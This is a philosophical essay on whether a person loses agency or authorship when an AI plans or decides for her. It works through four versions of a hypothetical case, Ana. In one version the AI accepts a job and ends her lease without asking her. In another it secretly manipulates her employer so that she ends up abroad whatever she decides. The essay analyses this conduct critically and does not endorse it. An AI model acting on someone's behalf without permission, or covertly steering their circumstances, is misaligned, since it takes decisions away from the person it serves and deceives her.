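# Human agency and authorship when AI decides first

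## What it means for an AI to decide first

An AI system decides first when it settles a question about someone's life before that person does. It can do this by drawing up a complete plan that nobody requested, by acting on a forecast of what the person would choose, or by steering events towards a result it has already picked. People have long done the same to one another. Parents choose their children's schools, and families in many societies arrange marriages. A software assistant with access to a person's mail, calendar and bank account can decide first in far more of that person's life, and may decide better than the person would.

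The objection to an AI's plan is clear if the plan is bad or secretly serves someone else. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether a person loses anything when the AI judges well, acts in her interest and reaches a result she is glad of. Part of the disagreement arises because different writers use words such as "agency" and "autonomy" to mean different things.

In a hypothetical example, Ana must choose between staying in her town and taking a job abroad. In all four versions of her story, the AI serves only her interests and can judge better than she can how each life would go. She ends up abroad each time and, looking back, approves of the move. The versions differ only in how she comes to move.

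### Agency, autonomy and authorship

Agency is the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively. Ana has it if she can want a different life, work out how to get one, and get it.

Autonomy is self-government, which means being moved by one's own aims and judgements. The idea owes much to Immanuel Kant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* recounts that he urged his readers to use their own understanding "without direction from another". Kant had the moral law in mind, but most philosophers who now write about personal autonomy apply the idea to any choice, including one like Ana's, where neither answer is morally wrong.

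The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint and, on some views, with enough resources to make one's desires effective, while autonomy concerns whether those desires are authentic and independent. With a passport, some savings and an open offer, Ana is free to leave, but if she wants to leave only because someone has worked on her for months, her autonomy is in doubt. The same entry allows that a person can be autonomous in general but not in one part of life, as some addicted smokers are. So we can ask whether this one decision was Ana's own without claiming that her assistant has undermined her autonomy in general.

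An influential view holds that a desire is a person's own when they endorse it. To endorse a desire, plan or choice is to approve of it on reflection, whoever produced it. In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people act autonomously when a higher-order desire backs the desire they act on. Ana, for example, wants to go abroad, and she also wants that desire to be the one she acts on. On Frankfurt's account, the origin of either desire doesn't matter, so a plan that an AI wrote can be fully hers once she endorses it.

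The standard objection is that a hypnotist could plant both the wish to leave and the approval of that wish, and the theory would then give us no way to distinguish the hypnotised person from the self-governing one. John Christman responded by adding history to the test, so that how a person came to have a desire counts as well as what she now thinks of it. This revision has its own problem because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can endorse a desire and still object to how others brought them to it. Ana could be glad of the move and sorry about how it came about, even though her AI, unlike the hypnotist, plants no wishes in her. From the objection we can conclude that approval at the end does not always make up for what came before, but not whether anything needs making up for when nobody has tampered with her wishes.

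Authorship means shaping one's own life through successive decisions. A woman who did not choose her inheritance, posting or marriage might endorse all three and still have authored little of her life. Unlike agency, which is a capacity that a person can keep for years without using, authorship requires actually making decisions.

Deference is acting on another's judgement in place of one's own, as most patients do with a surgeon. Pre-emption is an AI settling a question before the person concerned has decided it. Ana can choose to defer, whereas pre-emption is something the AI does to her. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses a similar term differently. For him, a pre-emptive reason is an instruction that replaces a person's own reasons and is not merely weighed along with them. His term describes how Ana treats an instruction once she has it, while pre-emption here refers to the AI deciding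 before she does.

### Ana's case in four versions

In version 1, Ana frames the question and the AI answers it. She has had the offer for a week and has worked out that she cares most about interesting work and seeing her parents several times a year. She asks which choice serves those aims better, and the AI recommends going. Ana chose what to ask, when to ask it and how to judge the options. Nothing happens until she acts, and she may defer to the answer or argue with it.

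In version 2, she has not been thinking of leaving when the AI presents a complete plan unasked. The plan names an employer, a city, a flat near the office, a moving date and a budget for flights home. She reads it carefully, likes it and says yes, though she could have said no. The AI's pre-emption is partial because she still decides whether to go. But the AI has already settled every earlier question, including whether leaving is worth considering at all, which cities to compare, and how to weigh a better job against less time with her parents.

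Version 3 removes the last question too. Before she has considered the job offer, the AI correctly predicts from years of her messages that she would take it, so it accepts on her behalf and gives notice on her flat. She finds out afterwards. She can still back out, but she no longer faces the choice the AI predicted, because backing out now means withdrawing an acceptance and dealing with a lease that is running out. If she goes along with it, an onlooker could not tell whether the AI had understood what she wanted or had just made it harder for her to stay.

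In version 4, the AI arranges events so that she ends up in the same place whatever she decides. She weighs the offer for a month, entirely on her own. If she declines, the AI has arranged for her present employer to close her post and offer her a transfer to the same foreign city, and it has further plans in case she refuses that. If she accepts, she moves without the AI using any of these plans, and she never hears of them.

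Versions 3 and 4 depart from ordinary choice in opposite directions, so the numbering is not a ranking from harmless to harmful. In version 3, Ana does no deliberating, but the result still follows her preferences. If she had preferred to stay, the AI would have predicted that and turned the job down. In version 4, she does all the deliberating, but the result would have been the same if she had decided otherwise. Anyone who finds one clearly worse than the other has already taken a view on what matters in a choice.

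### Three losses that are easy to confuse

Complaints about this kind of help tend to run together three things that can happen separately.

Someone who lets an assistant make her plans for ten years may become worse at making them. Experiments can test whether relying on the assistant causes the decline. A person can lose a skill like this and keep everything else. A driver who can no longer find her way without satellite navigation still chooses her destination and gets there.

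A person can lose control over outcomes, measured here by dependence, or how much the final outcome would differ if the person chose differently. In version 4, Ana's location does not depend on her decision at all. She has lost no skill, and may even have gained some during her month of thinking. Control can shrink without AI or ill will, as when hail ruins a farmer's well-planned crop.

A person can also lose authorship while skill and approval remain. Version 2 is the clearest case. Ana could have written the plan herself, she had the power to refuse it, and she likes it. Practice or an "undo" button would not restore whatever she may have lost, because she still has both the ability and the veto. Whether she has lost anything of value is disputed, and having a word for it does not settle the dispute.

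Researchers who study how people use computers have begun to make a similar distinction. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers published between 2013 and July 2025, sorts the risks that AI poses to people's sense of self into four groups. It places 72 of the papers under agency and autonomy, and 62 under identity, authorship and self-perception. At least 32 papers therefore fall under both, which suggests that the two concerns often arise together. The counts are rough, since one researcher coded the full set and the team did not measure agreement between coders.

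"Authorship" in that literature is also mostly about voice. In the review's example, an applicant reads an essay written with AI help and feels that it "does not sound like me". Ana's plan, however, might sound exactly like her. *AI-Mediated Self* draws a contrast closer to her case, between people who work towards a future they have considered and chosen and people "following one that the system has made convincing". This contrast is hard to apply to Version 2, where Ana considers and chooses the plan but also finds it convincing because the AI built it to suit her.

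### What assistants already do unprompted

Assistants on sale in late 2026 handle version 1 routinely and come close to version 2, mostly on smaller matters than emigration. OpenAI's dots, personal agents that keep working after the user has closed the app, "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In one OpenAI example, a dot notices that a television its user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes setting up a dot, entering nothing else, and soon receiving observations from it. When dots launched in September, their unprompted work was limited to read-only research, according to *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026). Meta's agent Muse waits for the user to state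 a goal, then plans and pursues it by filling in forms, booking travel and negotiating, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects personal agents to work on people's careers and relationships too, which are questions as large as Ana's. Google's Gemini can telephone businesses and pay by card for users in the United States, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). Most of these agents still need approval before taking any serious step. A dot can buy things, but its user must confirm each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). The same article quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will in time delegate purchases entirely, within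 limits they set beforehand. That would bring shopping part of the way to version 3, since the agent could choose and pay for an item before its user had considered it. An assistant that accepts a job based on a forecast of its user's answer remains hypothetical, as does all of version 4.

### Three positions

Designers of such assistants tend to treat acting unprompted as a problem of costs and benefits. An's *When Should the Agent Speak?* surveys work on always-on assistants and organises it around a single rule: the assistant should step in if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. According to the survey, recent research has dealt with the cost only in fragments, as false alarms, mental load, breaches of social convention and computing power. If engineers drove all four close to zero, the assistant should, under this rule, go ahead with almost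 any plan that would do Ana good. The dispute is over whether the calculation leaves out a cost.

One position is that people should author their own lives, so Ana loses something of value when an AI lays out her path, even if the path is good and she approves of it. Another is that she needs control, which requires outcomes to depend on her choices, whoever drew up the plan. A third is that she loses nothing that matters by following a better plan.

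## The case that a life should be authored by the person living it

Anyone who thinks Ana should author her own life has to show that deciding has value apart from its results. Her knowledge of her own tastes doesn't help the case, because in her story the AI judges better than she does. The fact that most people would hate to hand over the choice of a career or a spouse doesn't settle much either. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* argues that a person can hold all the values that supposedly explain this reluctance and still see no reason to choose for herself where she believes others would choose better, since she could pursue those values in decisions where she judges as well as anyone. A successful argument has to explain what is wrong with following a plan that is better than her own.

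### Mill on choosing a plan of life

The best-known attempt to make this case is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which criticizes deference to custom. Mill complained that people of his day asked what others of their rank usually did and had stopped asking what they themselves preferred.

Mill gave three reasons not to follow a custom merely because it exists. First, other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Second, the lesson they drew may be right in general but wrong for someone whose circumstances or character are unusual. Third, following a custom blindly develops nothing in a person, even if the custom is good and suits him. By assumption, Ana's AI judges well and builds the plan around her, so the first two reasons don't apply, and Mill's case against it depends on the third.

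Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation". Someone who chooses his own plan has to observe, foresee, gather material and judge between options, and then needs firmness to hold to his decision. Mill accepted that a person might be "guided in some good path" and kept out of harm's way without doing any of this, but asked what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He thought that what sort of people we are matters, as well as what we do. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try court cases and even say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange the men and women of his day for these automatons, although he considered those men and women "starved specimens" of what nature could produce.

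The automaton example doesn't help much with Ana's case, because almost everyone would prefer a world of people to a world of machines for reasons unconnected with who plans what, and Ana remains a person in all four versions. Mill's remarks on the faculties are more relevant to her case, but they combine two claims. The first is that mental powers, like muscles, improve only with use. If so, their decline is one more bad result of following plans, and a defender of the AI could respond by recommending mental exercise. The second is that using these powers is itself part of living well, so a life without their use is worse even if it goes smoothly. Only the second claim gives deciding a value beyond its results.

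Even that claim falls short of what Mill wanted. As *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* points out, people with no free choice, such as slaves, can still exercise their rational capacities. In version 4, Ana uses every faculty on Mill's list for a month, although the AI has already fixed where she will live. If exercise were all that mattered, there would be no objection to an AI running her life as long as it kept her busy with hard problems. Another of Mill's views would rule this out. *Autonomy and Options*, a paper on the range of choice that a good life requires, quotes his view that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". This view concerns whose plan it is, and it needs a separate argument.

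### Raz on being part author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz built a theory of political freedom around the idea that people should author their own lives. As Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Raz's autonomous person is "part author of his own life". Whether a life is autonomous depends on how it came about and what it might have been, as well as what it is. Raz describes people fashioning their destiny "through successive decisions throughout their lives". He judges lives, while many other philosophers judge a person's powers at a given moment. He thinks the capacity to choose is valuable only because exercising it is valuable.

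Raz names three conditions for authorship. A person needs certain mental abilities, including rational competence, the ability to plan and some self-awareness. She needs an adequate range of options. And she needs independence, which means that nobody coerces or manipulates her.

Two imaginary cases show what "adequate" options are. A man trapped in a pit has only trivial choices, such as whether to sleep now or a little later. A woman on an island is hunted by a fierce animal and can think only about staying alive. Her choices all matter enormously, but none is about what kind of life to have. Neither person is autonomous. On Burra's account, Raz wants a mixture of large choices, such as careers and friends, and small ones, such as when to comb one's hair. The options must be varied enough to let a person move about, use her imagination and occupy her mind, and must leave her free to think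 about more than protecting the life she already has. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, the pianist's options are inadequate even if he could live contentedly without the piano.

The independence condition matters more where an AI is involved. Coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's. Two people may have identical options, one through bad luck and the other because somebody arranged it. Raz holds that the arranger always invades autonomy, whereas bad luck need not. Coercion can also insult a person by treating her as unable to run her own life, even when it does her very little harm. Ana therefore has grounds for complaint even if she is happy with the result.

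It is less clear how far the complaint extends to gentle steering. To nudge people is to arrange a choice so that they tend to pick a particular option. Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, observes that everyone at least suspects that nudging offends against autonomy, but that it has proved difficult to say why. *Autonomy and Options* argues that interference by other people, compared with natural obstacles, affects the value of someone's options less than philosophers commonly maintain. If that is right, Ana should not mind an AI narrowing her choices much more than she would mind a weak job market doing so.

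The man in the pit and the hounded woman show what authorship requires better than they show why it is valuable, because both lives are plainly miserable. *Autonomy and Options* therefore replaces the man in the pit with someone contented. She has the life she wants, and she has it because she would choose it if given the choice, but she has no control over whether she gets it. Her position is almost exactly Ana's in version 3. If her life still seems to lack something, living on one's own terms must involve more than satisfaction. However, the argument works only on readers who sense a lack, and a believer in better plans may not sense one.

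If an AI sends Ana an honest and complete plan, all three of Raz's conditions still hold, because she is competent, she can refuse, and nobody has threatened or tricked her. Yet a person who received such a plan for every question in her life would mostly approve decisions and seldom make them. The conditions make authorship possible but do not guarantee it, and the word "part" does not specify how large a part is enough. Raz also defended obeying authorities who know better, so his ideal cannot forbid all deference.

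### Nozick's three machines

Robert Nozick (1974) tests the same intuition in *The Experience Machine*, a passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines scientists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached. To remove possible complaints, he lets her pick two years of experiences from a large library, forget that she is in the tank, and come out briefly every two years to pick again. He still expects most readers to refuse, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob". And they want contact with something deeper than a world that people have made.

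Nozick was arguing against the view that only the feel of our experiences matters to us. Ana's case doesn't raise that issue, because she really does move abroad. But Nozick goes on to imagine machines without the tank's faults. The transformation machine turns its user into whatever sort of person she would like to be, while keeping her the same individual. This answers the complaint that a person in the tank is a blob, but Nozick thinks people would still not plug in to the experience machine after using it. He suggests that they may want to make a difference in the world. So he adds the result machine, which produces in the world "any result you would produce" and contributes the user's share to any joint activity. With this machine, the novel exists and other people can read it.

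Nozick writes that the most disturbing thing about the machines he imagines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that we may want to live, in the active sense of the verb, in contact with reality.

Of the three, only the result machine resembles Ana's assistant. It delivers what its user would have produced, so it deceives nobody and has no goals of its own. Ana cannot complain that the results are fake, unwanted, or worse than her own, only that she did not produce them. Anyone who still recoils must think that acting has some value apart from what it achieves. Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, writing that the contact with reality we want includes "creating new actuality ourselves", and that we want our choosing to be actual and free, not just to appear so.

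This argument is thin. Nozick gives the result machine a single sentence, and he offers a reaction to it without the reason a sceptic would want. The machine also takes over far more than Ana's AI does. If the AI accepts a job for her, she still has to do the job, find friends and get used to a foreign city. Nozick had no objection to the experience machine "in limited doses", and someone who shares his unease could likewise accept an assistant that produces a few results but object to one that produces most of them.

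### Whether people refuse only because they prefer what they have

The main objection to Nozick is that people may turn the machine down because of status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what they already have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reviews the experiments. When Dan Weijers gave participants Nozick's 1974 scenario, 84% preferred reality. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version and found that 71% did.

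In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed checking for the bias by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. If they valued reality for its own sake, most should want to get out. Felipe De Brigard ran a version of this test in 2010. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality, but that figure comes from his harshest scenario, in which participants learned that their real life was in a prison. When he told them nothing about life outside, they split almost evenly. Nozick had explicitly set aside comparisons with dire alternatives, so the prison scenario is a poor test of his claim. But even an even split is far below 84%, which suggests that attachment to the familiar explains a good part of the original refusals.

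Weijers tried to reduce the bias in another way, by asking participants to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in the machine and had enjoyed most of her best experiences there. A slim majority, 55%, chose the machine for her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this study sounder than De Brigard's, which had a small sample and included few details about its method. Both men tested only students at English-speaking universities. The other 45% of Weijers's participants chose reality for the stranger even though she would have less pleasure there, which suggests that reality matters to some people.

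Other philosophers have tried to avoid the bias by asking people to compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one in the machine, without anyone having to move from one to the other. Richard Rowland found that more than 90% thought a stranger should choose the real one. But he did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what someone who thinks only pleasure matters would say, so the figure proves little.

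These experiments asked people to weigh pleasure against contact with reality, or to compare a real life with a simulated one. None tested the result machine, whose user gets real results. The findings therefore don't refute Nozick's unease about a machine that lives our lives for us, but they make that unease less reliable as evidence, since people who have always done things for themselves might recoil from any device that did those things instead. In a reversed test, researchers would tell participants that a device had for years been producing what they took to be their own achievements, then ask whether they would switch it off if the results stayed just as good. If most participants kept it running, Nozick's defenders would need better support for their view than this unease.

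### Hurka on saying no nine times

Thomas Hurka's paper "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) offers an argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to a machine. Gustafsson (2019) sets it out in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* to attack it. Hurka treats agency as an ideal of making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. A person who chooses the best of ten options gets the same outcome as a person who has only that option, but she is also responsible for nine other things not happening. She can, in Hurka's words, "say no nine times", so on his view her agency extends further.

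On this view, Ana has a precise complaint about version 2. The AI compared the cities and the employers and discarded all but one of each. The only option Ana herself rejects is staying at home.

One problem with Hurka's argument is that it counts every rejection, including absurd ones. Gustafsson imagines an employer who offers an employee her present salary and also lets her choose any lower one, without pressuring her to accept less. She can now reject a great many options, and it is hard to believe that this does her any good. Hurka had considered whether trivial options count, meaning options with no bearing on goals that structure days or years of a life. A large pay cut would affect years of her life, so it is not trivial in that sense, but she has no reason to choose it. Hurka does concede that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking.

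A natural repair is to say that rejecting an option adds value only when the option had something in its favour. Refusing to stay near her parents would then count for Ana, and refusing a pay cut would not. But Gustafsson has a further argument, and the repair runs into it. Suppose a person might buy insurance, go without it, or get it free. Reasonable people can differ over whether to buy it or go without, but everyone should prefer getting it free. If freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, five things seem to follow:

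- Being able to buy or go without offers better freedom of choice than having to buy.
- Adding free insurance to those two options does not make the person's freedom of choice worse.
- The three options together offer no better freedom of choice than free insurance alone, because nobody has reason to take the other two.
- A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, so no such position can be better than another in this respect.
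- "At least as good as" carries over. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

These claims contradict one another. Having only free insurance offers freedom of choice as good as having all three options (free insurance, paid insurance and no insurance). Having all three offers freedom at least as good as choosing between paid insurance and none, and that choice offers better freedom than having only paid insurance. The claims therefore imply that having only free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having only paid insurance, although neither offers any. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is valuable only as a means to other things.

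Hurka can avoid the contradiction by denying that inferior options add nothing, but he then has to accept that the employee benefits from her extra salaries. Someone who adopts the repair has to give up a different claim, perhaps the one Gustafsson discusses, that extra options never make freedom of choice worse. On the view that rejects this claim, valuable choice requires at least two options that a person could reasonably take, and adding one that beats all the others destroys it. Oddly, the better the AI's plan, the less Ana's choice would then be worth as a choice, since a plan clearly superior to everything else would leave her nothing to decide.

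### Chang on choices with no best option

Ruth Chang argues that many important decisions have no best option for an AI to find. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. If these choices were hard because of ignorance, as people usually assume, a well-informed AI could settle them.

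Chang replies by imagining a small improvement to one option. Suppose Ana compares the job abroad with her life at home and judges that neither is better. The employer then offers slightly more money. The job is now better than it was, but Ana still does not judge it better than staying. If the original job and staying had been equally good, any improvement would have made the job better than staying. It did not, so they were not equally good, even though neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in kind.

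Chang uses a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet to show that ignorance is not the explanation. A person who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to her now. She may judge that neither tastes better, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie, and she is not missing any information. If Ana's choice has the same structure, a perfect forecast of both lives would not settle it.

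On Chang's view, commitment settles the choice. Most reasons come from facts about the options, and Chang calls these "given reasons". When these reasons are on a par, a person can create a new one by putting herself behind some feature of one option. Someone choosing between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and may thereby make it true that she has most reason to become a philosopher. Another person facing the same choice can commit to the financial security of law and be equally right. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the Institute for Ethics in AI's account of one of Chang's talks, gives the example of a woman who commits to Harry and so makes him the best partner for her, though until then he was only on a par with Tom and Dick.

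If this is correct, no AI could have found Ana's right answer in advance, because there was none until she committed herself. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports Chang's view that machines, however sophisticated, cannot exercise this power for us. Her argument is stronger than Mill's or Nozick's in one respect. Unlike them, she doesn't have to persuade us that choosing is worth something even when somebody else already knows the answer, because she denies that anybody does.

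The argument is also narrower, since it applies only when options are on a par. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a choice depends on its structure rather than on how much is at stake. Chang's examples of possible hard choices include hairstyles and toasters. A grave medical decision may have a clear best answer, and her argument gives no reason against leaving that decision to a machine. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomes help from technology and accepts that machines will make some choices for us, but she worries that current designs leave no room for hard choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, similarly argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify when options are incommensurable. Such an agent could present a plan to Ana as the best one even if no plan was best.

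Philosophers dispute both parts of Chang's account. John Broome, among others, thinks that in many such cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang concedes that if so, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily. An AI could then toss the coin as well as Ana could. But Chang thinks indeterminacy fails to explain why tossing a coin between two careers seems so wrong. Many also find it strange that people could create reasons by an act of will. A critic could say that Ana's commitment matters only because it makes her more likely to persevere and be happy, which a good forecaster could take into account beforehand. Chang would answer that predicting a commitment is different from making one, and that the reason exists only once Ana has made it.

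Commitment can come late, which is a harder problem for anyone using the argument against Ana's AI. Chang says that a person can commit to building a life with George even if he has been only a casual fling. Ana could likewise find herself abroad because of the AI and then commit to her life there. People also often fail to commit when no AI is involved. They take the path of least resistance or please their parents, which Chang calls drifting and accepts as a rational response to a hard choice. "Law schools are populated with drifters," she writes. Commitment, as Chang describes it, is something an AI cannot do for Ana. Whether the AI stops her from committing by deciding first depends on how readily people commit to lives they did not choose.

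### Vallor on plans made from the past

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, gives a reason to expect people to drift. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares today's AI systems to mirrors because they are made from records of what people have already said and done, and reflect the patterns in those records. She takes from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset the idea that human beings have no fixed nature and must continually make themselves. She fears that we will treat the reflection as a guide to what we can become, and fail to make ourselves.

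Ana's AI in version 3 knows her from years of messages, and it may describe the woman who wrote them perfectly. But in thinking about the offer, she would also have decided whether to go on being that woman, and the AI acts before she has the chance. The same point applies to advice about what has worked for other people. Mill thought it absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before, but he also held that each person must find out which part of "recorded experience" applies to him. He wanted people to try new ways of living, for which no records exist yet.

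But human planning also draws on the past. Ana's own plans would come from her habits, her parents' example and what her friends have done, and an AI might combine old material into a life that none of them would have thought of. Vallor's argument is therefore strongest against a system that predicts what its user will want and brings it about, because this removes occasions when she might have surprised herself. It is weaker against a system that proposes unfamiliar options and waits for her to decide.

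### Which versions of Ana's story the position rules out

People who hold this position need not object to version 1. Ana raises the question, weighs the answer and acts on it, and Mill thought other people's experience deserved some deference.

Version 3 most clearly violates the idea that people should author their own lives. The AI does what the result machine does, and Ana doesn't exercise her judgement or reject anything before the acceptance goes out. Only a follower of Chang has much reason to be lenient, because Ana can still commit to the move once she knows about it.

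The arguments differ on version 4. Ana exercises all her faculties, and she may commit herself wholeheartedly to going, so a defender who relied only on Mill's argument about faculties or Chang's about commitment would find little wrong. But version 4 fails Raz's independence condition, because the AI has secretly arranged her circumstances to get its way. Hurka's argument gives a second objection, that staying was never open to her, so her refusal to stay determined nothing. *Autonomy and Options* describes a person in a similar position, who deliberates over several options and happens to pick the only one she really had. When she learns the truth, she judges that her choice lacked something significant.

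An ambiguity that *Autonomy and Options* finds in Mill explains why Version 2 divides people who otherwise agree. Mill condemned polygamous marriage among the Mormons as a form of slavery for women, while accepting that the women entered it freely. These women had autonomous lives if an autonomous life is one that a person has autonomously chosen, but not if it is one in which she goes on making her own decisions. *Autonomy and Options* adopts the second view, though it allows for binding commitments that leave a person enough to decide later.

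On the view that one free choice is enough, Ana's yes makes the plan hers, even though the AI wrote all of it. People who think authorship takes continuing decisions cannot judge version 2 from the yes alone, because their answer depends on what happens after she arrives. If she chooses her own friends, changes the budget and decides for herself whether to stay a second year, the plan was one episode in a life she is still shaping. If the AI has another complete plan ready each time a question comes up, and she likes and approves every one, they will say she has stopped being the author, even though no single approval marked the change.

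## The case that control requires outcomes to depend on one's choices

People who care most about control ask whether Ana would have ended up somewhere else if she had chosen differently. It matters little to them who wrote her plan or how many such plans she approves in her life. In their view, she controls where she lives if her choice makes that difference, even if she got the whole idea from an AI. If she would have ended up in the same place anyway, her choice has no effect, however carefully she makes it.

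Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, developed this position in the short essay *Free to Optimize* (2009). He writes that people live by their own strength when they can steer their own futures, at least imperfectly, and partly understand what follows from their actions. Human helpers cannot foresee or arrange very much, so they leave people a good deal to steer, but a far more intelligent helper might leave them nothing. Yudkowsky worries about help so strong that it "optimizes away the links" between a good outcome and the person's own choices.

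### The gift of $250

In his example, an extremely powerful AI studies your mind and surroundings and forecasts that, without help, you will make $999,750. To ensure you have at least $1,000,000, it gives you $250. You then make $999,750, as you would have anyway.

Two speakers in the essay disagree about how much of the $1,000,000 is your own doing. An optimist credits you with 99.975% of it, since the AI added only $250. A sceptic argues that if you had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the full amount, so your efforts made no difference to the total.

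The optimist and the sceptic both measure dependence, but they hold different things fixed when they imagine you slacking. The optimist holds the $250 gift fixed, so if you earn nothing from now on, $250 is all you will have. The sceptic holds fixed the AI's policy of making up any shortfall it foresees. The essay also considers two gifts of $1,000,000. One comes from an AI that, like the first, wants you to have at least $1,000,000, but gives you the full amount however much you are going to earn. The other comes from an AI that wants you to have exactly $1,999,750.

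| What the AI does | Total if you work | Total if you slack, gift fixed | Dependence, gift fixed | Total if you slack, policy fixed | Dependence, policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $250 so that you have at least $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives a flat $1,000,000, however much you will earn, so that you have at least $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
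| Gives $1,000,000 so that you have exactly $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 | $1,999,750 | $0 |

The sceptic therefore thinks that an AI giving you a flat $1 million interferes less with your life than one giving you $250. The sceptic says the first AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less", which the optimist finds absurd.

The zero in the top row applies only to earnings below the AI's target. If the AI's forecasts are always right and its target is T, someone who earns E ends up with the larger of E and T. All earnings below T lead to the same total, but each dollar earned above T increases it. If you had been going to work harder and make $1,500,000, you would have kept all of it. The AI guarantees you a minimum, but you still control how far above it you end up.

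Yudkowsky's AI pays first, based on a forecast, and people disagree about whether a choice can make a difference to something that has already happened. If the AI instead waited until you had finished earning and then made up the difference, nobody would dispute that slacking cost you nothing, since the payment would come after your slacking and because of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The sceptic's defence relies on a puzzle that William Newcomb stated in 1960. Neal (2026) describes the usual set-up in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take that box alone. She knows all this and believes the predictor is likely to be right.

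Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about, supports taking both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque one and taking both always brings an extra $1,000. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one could expect on learning that one had done it, supports taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million and people who take both usually don't. If the predictor is right in a proportion R of cases, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000, while two-boxers average (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxers therefore do better on average whenever R is above 50.05%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

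Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's paradox without a consensus. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes a remark that people divide almost evenly over the puzzle, with many thinking that the other half "is just being silly".

The optimist regards the $250 as already settled, just as a two-boxer regards the contents of the opaque box. The sceptic is a one-boxer, who thinks that if someone decides to slack, then the AI foresaw the slacking and paid $1,000,000. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) traces the two answers to two definitions of free choice, which it presents as equally reasonable. One requires the choice to be independent of the prediction, while the other requires that the prediction would have been different if the choice had been. If that is right, learning more about the AI would not settle the disagreement over the $250, because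 the two already agree about what the AI did and what it would have done.

Neal thinks the answer depends on how the predictor works. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns can be accurate enough to create the puzzle, and Neal thinks a person facing one should take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating her thoughts. If the simulation is itself conscious, as some theories of mind imply, she cannot tell while deliberating whether she is the original or the simulation, and her decision may determine what goes in the box. Neal thinks even causal reasoning then favours taking one box. On this view, the optimist would be right about an AI that forecast your earnings from old payslips, but an AI that ran a copy of you would have made its gift because of your own thinking.

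Even on the sceptic's view, control shrinks gradually as forecasts improve. Suppose the AI always predicts correctly that you will work, but would predict your slacking only with probability p. If it failed to predict your slacking, you would get the usual $250. Slacking would then lose you (1 − p) × $999,750 on average. If p is 90%, that is $99,975, a tenth of the original dependence.

### Whether the AI's reasoning should matter

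The optimist objects that the sceptic's values have become strangely fussy. The sceptic would be content with $250 from an AI that had nothing more to give, or from one that had not forecast the total so precisely. The gift and everything that follows are the same in each case, so the optimist sees no reason why the worth of your achievement should depend on "the exact algorithm" the AI uses. The optimist adds that one-boxers are supposed to care only about what works.

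The sceptic answers that this depends on the goal. Someone trying to cure cancer shouldn't mind whether she or an AI finds the cure. But the sceptic cares about making a million through one's own efforts, so it matters how the money is made. If people don't want an outside agent to steer them too hard, an AI that means to help them has to respect that. The sceptic also points out that the algorithm has visible effects, since the AI probably wouldn't have handed over exactly $250 unless it was making up a shortfall of that amount.

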